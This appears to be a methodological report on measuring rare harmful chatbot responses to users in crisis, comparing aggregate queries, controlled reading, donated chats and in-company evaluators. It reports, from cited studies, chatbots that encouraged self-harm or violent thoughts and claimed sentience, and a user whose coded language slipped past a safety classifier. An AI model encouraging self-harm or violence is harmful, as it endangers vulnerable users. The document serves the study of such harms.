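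The team assumes that 1 in 1,000 conversations involves a crisis and that the assistant responds harmfully in a tenth of those, or 1 in 10,000 conversations. Real rates of related problems may be similar. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

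### How many cases a sample contains

Each team in Anthropic's pilot had a sample of 250,000 conversations. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a harmful response, that sample contains about 25. Suppose the classifier used to find them has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the harmful responses) and 99% specificity (it ignores 99% of everything else). The table compares this case with a behaviour found in 1 of 100 conversations.

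| In 250,000 conversations | Rate of 1 in 10,000 | Rate of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 25 | 2,500 |
| True cases flagged | 22 or 23 | 2,250 |
| Other conversations flagged | 2,500 | 2,475 |
| Total flagged | about 2,520 | 4,725 |
| Share of flags that are true | 0.9% | 48% |
| Time to read every flag, at five minutes each | 210 hours | 394 hours |

A real audit of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, came close to the right-hand column (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Simulations*). Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how a language model had rated them, and found talk of suicide or self-harm in six, or 1%. The model had flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its flags were right. With only six cases, though, the model's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

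Researchers who know a classifier's error rates can correct its total:

true rate = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. If the team believes the classifier's specificity is 99% but it is really 98.9%, the corrected estimate will be about 11% too high at a true rate of 1 in 100. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the same error makes the estimate 12 times what it should be.

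### Aggregate-only queries

If the company hides any group smaller than 50, the team would get no count from a perfect classifier, because there are only 25 cases. The imperfect classifier's 2,520 flags are above the minimum, so the team would get a count about 100 times the true number.

With a larger sample of 700,000 conversations, the team could expect about 70 true cases, which would almost always meet the minimum of 50, but the number of false flags would grow in proportion.

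At a rate of 1 in 100, aggregate queries are a good choice. The team could divide 2,500 cases by month or model version and still have large groups. A checker could read 400 of the flagged conversations in about 33 hours and measure the share of false flags to within five percentage points. A smaller check of unflagged conversations would show whether the classifier was missing many cases.

The question about repeated sessions is harder. Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. They found that moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had given feedback on, but they could not tell whether people's conversations were changing or different people were giving feedback.

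A company can link sessions without showing them to anyone. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tracked conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot over time, ran classifiers on them and reported only totals covering more than 200 users. An outside team could ask for the same analysis, but the classifiers' errors would still outnumber the real cases of a rare harm.

### A trusted research environment

In a controlled environment, the team can read the 2,520 flagged conversations and remove the false positives. This requires record-level access and takes one person more than five weeks. One reader is not enough, because experts disagree about what counts as a bad response. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate responses to users in distress, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Two readers would need 420 hours in total, plus a third person to settle disagreements.

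A second classifier could save most of that time. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would cut the 2,520 conversations to about 45 but lose two more true cases. Two language models would probably share many mistakes, so the real saving would be smaller. The team should read some of the discarded conversations to find out.

Reading unflagged conversations at random is very unlikely to turn up the cases that the first classifier missed, because there are only two or three among about 247,500. If the team read 3,000 and found none, it could conclude only that the rate among unflagged conversations was probably below 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate it is studying. Stamatis and colleagues used a better method. They ran their model four times on each conversation and, in one batch, followed up even the 318 that it had flagged only once or twice. Clinicians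 read the ones among these that the app's own safety classifier had missed, and found none in which the chatbot had failed to offer help.

Measuring change over time takes much more data. Suppose the assistant responds harmfully in 10% of crisis conversations during a user's first five sessions, and in 15% after the twentieth. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team needs about 680 crisis conversations from each stage. With a crisis classifier as accurate as the one above, the team would have to screen about 1.5 million conversations and read the roughly 16,500 it flagged. The reading would take one person nearly 1,400 hours, so the team would need a second classifier.

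The team should also follow the same people from early to late sessions. Users who reach a twentieth session differ from those who gave up after three, so comparing the two groups could produce a trend that no individual experienced. The team needs to compare sessions on the same version of the model, or adjust for updates. Linked histories are the records most easily traced to a person, so the committee should release them only for users with a confirmed crisis and a comparison group, and limit the text that readers see.

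Who runs the environment matters as much as its security. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) describes SafeInsights, a hub through which education platforms run researchers' code on pupils' data. Each platform reviews both the code and the results before release. Under the same arrangement, an AI company would review findings about its own product before they were released.

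### Donated chats

Researchers can avoid the company altogether by asking users for their conversations. Most do this in one of four ways.

**Export tools.** ChatGPT users can download their whole history and share it. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which is unrelated to OpenAI's paper of the same name, researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for 202,590 conversations. The timestamped histories run from December 2022 to February 2026, so researchers can follow one person for years. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which uses the same group of donors, reports that a script on each donor's computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. Europeans can also demand their data under the GDPR. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers built a website that guided donors through such a request. Donors had to share their conversations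 but could withhold other files, such as uploaded images.

Commercial brokers now collect exports as well. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used data from Measure Protocol, a firm that pays people for their ChatGPT or Gemini histories and supplied the researchers with de-identified copies.

**Browser extensions.** *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2025) introduces an extension that collects conversations from most chatbot websites. Users can rate replies and delete any conversation before it leaves their computer. In 2023, *Beyond Red Teaming*, from NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics, noted that extensions are costly to build, miss almost everything people do on their phones, and may draw legal threats from companies. The Center wanted AI companies to give users an easy way to donate their data, because its experience with social media suggested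 that an easier process attracts a more representative sample.

It also argued that donated chats avoid the privacy problems of social media feeds, since OpenAI's terms give users ownership of both their prompts and the replies. That seems too optimistic, because a chat about a sister's divorce contains her private information even if the user owns the chat. Donated chats therefore need the same protection as a company's logs.

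**Free use in exchange for consent.** WildChat gathered about a million conversations by offering free chatbot use to people who consented to share their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million, from about 210,000 users of a website that offered 25 models. These users knew they were being recorded, and the plain research page they used lacked the memory and other features of the usual product. Someone in a crisis at night would more likely open the regular app on their phone.

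**Public links.** Yan and colleagues built ShareChat by searching the Internet Archive for the addresses of conversations that people had made public. Of its 142,808 conversations, 102,740 are from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. The users were not performing for researchers, but they had not agreed to take part in research either. People also rarely post links to conversations they had during a personal crisis.

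#### Who donates

Most people decline to donate their chat histories, even when offered money. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users (27%) finished and donated their histories. The researchers later asked those 767 for a record of their paid survey work, and 425 agreed. Those who agreed differed little from the other donors in their demographics or use of ChatGPT. This is mildly reassuring, but everyone compared had already donated once, so we learn nothing about the people who refused at the start.

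For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters, and offered them $20 for their chat histories. They could therefore compare the 237 who accepted (21%) with those who refused. The donors had lower well-being and were more willing to confide in chatbots. They also chose which conversations to hand over. A donated sample could therefore contain too many people in distress and too few of their most painful conversations. These biases push the estimated rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

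Public collections also differ from one another. An automated filter marked 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with about 6% in WildChat. Conversations average 4.6 exchanges in ShareChat and 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Without a company's own logs, researchers can't tell which collection is closest to ordinary use.

#### What donation can do for the crisis study

The donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan gave about 162 conversations each. At that rate, the team would need about 1,550 donors to reach 250,000 conversations. If 27% of people accept, it would have to ask about 5,800 people, and paying each donor $20 would cost $31,000. It would then have perhaps 25 harmful responses, possibly from only a few people, so the estimated rate would be unreliable despite all that effort.

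Donation is much better at showing how harm develops. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own or their families' account. Many were recruited through a support group. When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. When they expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts a third of the time. Declarations of romantic interest, and claims by the chatbot to be sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues note that such talk could either prolong conversations or result from their length.

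Researchers can't calculate a population rate from 19 people chosen because something went wrong, but they can learn from those people's logs what a classifier should look for. Donors can also fill in questionnaires about loneliness or health and tell researchers what happened after they closed the app.

### An evaluator inside the company

An evaluator with enough access could test whether earlier sessions cause the harm. Logs can show that responses get worse, but the user's crisis may be deepening at the same time, which makes every reply harder to get right. For each of 20 confirmed cases, the evaluator could rerun the user's last message through the same model 100 times with the earlier sessions in memory and 100 times without them. If the share of harmful replies fell from 30% to 5% without the earlier sessions, those sessions would be at least part of the cause.

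The evaluator could also ask engineers what the logs leave out, and search far more logs. But the same classifier would flag about 100,900 of ten million conversations, including only 900 of the 1,000 true cases. Reading all the flagged conversations would take one person 8,400 hours, or more than four years, so full access is less useful if people still have to check the results.

Four of the Ash audit's six authors worked for Slingshot AI, the company that makes the chatbot. Out of 20,000 conversations, the team reported three about self-harm in which the user got no crisis resources. They counted all three as failures, even though two of the users had received such resources in nearby sessions. That is to their credit, but readers have to trust them about the other 19,997. An outside evaluator would be more convincing, as long as the company couldn't cut the findings.

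### The four designs compared

The times below come partly from earlier cases, such as Anthropic's pilot and UK Biobank's average wait, and partly from the arithmetic above.

| | Aggregate-only queries | Trusted research environment | Donated chats | Evaluator inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How common is a frequent behaviour? | How common is a rare one, and does it change over time? | How does harm develop among people who donate? | Do earlier sessions cause the harm? |
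| Privacy exposure | Low | High for about 2,500 conversations, higher with linked histories | High, though donors chose it | High, with most logs potentially in reach |
| Independence | Limited, since the company runs the software | Good if an intermediary holds the records | Very good | Depends on the contract |
| Time | About six months | Four months for access, then about two for reading | About three months to collect, then reading | Six weeks to four months on site, after negotiations |
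| Cost | Cheap computing, a lot of company staff time | 420 hours of expert reading, plus the environment | $31,000 in payments, plus reading | Months of specialists' time, and computing |
| Who can veto | The company | The committee, and the company unless a law compels it | Each donor; a company could also make exports harder | The company |
| How failure would show | It may not, since a wrong total looks like a right one | Readers disagree, or records leak | Results conflict with those from other samples | The evaluator reports gaps, if the contract allows it |

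The bottom row is the best argument against relying on aggregate queries alone because the failure it describes, unlike a leak or a disagreement between readers, can go unnoticed.

### When to ask for more access

The team should start with the least access that could answer its question and ask for more only when it can show why that access is not enough.

1. **Write down the result that would change a decision.** If the company would retrain the model at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the study doesn't need to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 12,000.
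2. **Use totals if they can be trusted.** Every group in the planned table should be well above the minimum size, and true flags should at least roughly equal false ones. With this classifier, they break even at about 1 case in 90 conversations.
3. **Read flagged conversations in a controlled environment** if the behaviour is too rare for totals.
4. **Request linked histories** only for a question about change, and only once reading has confirmed that there is something to follow.
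5. **Send in an evaluator** if the answer depends on rerunning the model or examining its internals, or if the company's figures conflict with other evidence and it can't explain why.

If the behaviour is found in 1 of 100 conversations, the team can use totals alone, with a reader checking a few hundred conversations. If it is found in 1 of 10,000, the team has to read the flagged conversations, and it also needs users' conversation histories to answer the question about repeated sessions.

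Better classifiers will shift this boundary. With a specificity of 99.99%, true and false flags would be equal in number at a prevalence of about 1 in 9,000, so totals would be nearly good enough for the crisis study. But someone would first have to confirm that specificity by checking about 30,000 harmless conversations and finding no false flags. That test would itself require access to conversations, offsetting the access saved on later studies.

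Donation doesn't fit on this ladder because it doesn't need the company's permission. If the company refuses to cooperate, the team should start collecting donations immediately. Donations are worth collecting even if the company cooperates, because the team can use them to check what it supplies.

### A staged scheme

For a rare and serious harm, the designs work better in sequence than alone.

In the aggregate scan, the company's software screens 250,000 conversations and returns totals. If a group is too small for its exact count to be shown, the output should show "fewer than 50", because omitting the group would look like a count of zero. For responses that could contribute to a death, even a few possible cases are a reason to continue. The team sets the threshold for continuing before it sees any results.

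**Committee-approved reading.** The committee checks the request against its usual criteria and the users' consent, and decides whether the scan justifies opening any conversations. If it approves, two clinicians read the 2,520 flagged conversations, with names masked, in an environment that the company doesn't control. They should confirm about 22 cases. If these are serious enough, the team can apply separately for a larger sample with linked histories.

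**Checked release.** The team can publish a total of 22 with its margin of error, but hardly any breakdown. Splitting 22 cases by age group or month would leave cells with fewer than ten cases, which the output checker would withhold. The team should paraphrase any examples, change details where a friend might recognise the user, and have a checker read the result. The UK Biobank breach is reason enough to release nothing before this check.

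If the scan takes one month, approval two months, reading six weeks and release one month, the team could publish the rate in about five and a half months. Answering the question about repeated sessions would take longer.

### Where the scheme is weakest

Readers never see cases that the classifier misses. In the Ash audit, one user invented a code of shapes and symbols for self-harm, with colours to show how close they were to acting. The app's safety classifier didn't trigger when the user later wrote only in the code. The team should test its classifier on donated histories from people who were harmed, which are more likely to contain such language than anything researchers would make up.

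The company also supplies the records, and a scan of incomplete data would look normal, as Facebook's did. With donors' permission, an intermediary could check for gaps by comparing their exported conversations with the company's records. If nothing was missing for 300 randomly chosen donors, the company had probably not left out more than about 1% of users like them. The company must not learn who the donors are until it has handed over the records, or it could take special care with theirs.

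People who refuse consent are a harder problem. If users in crisis opt out more often than others, careful reading cannot correct the rate. The company could compare the share of flagged conversations among users who agreed and users who refused, and publish only the ratio. But it would then be analysing the conversations of people who had said no to research, so the notice would have to disclose this in advance, and some of them would reasonably object.
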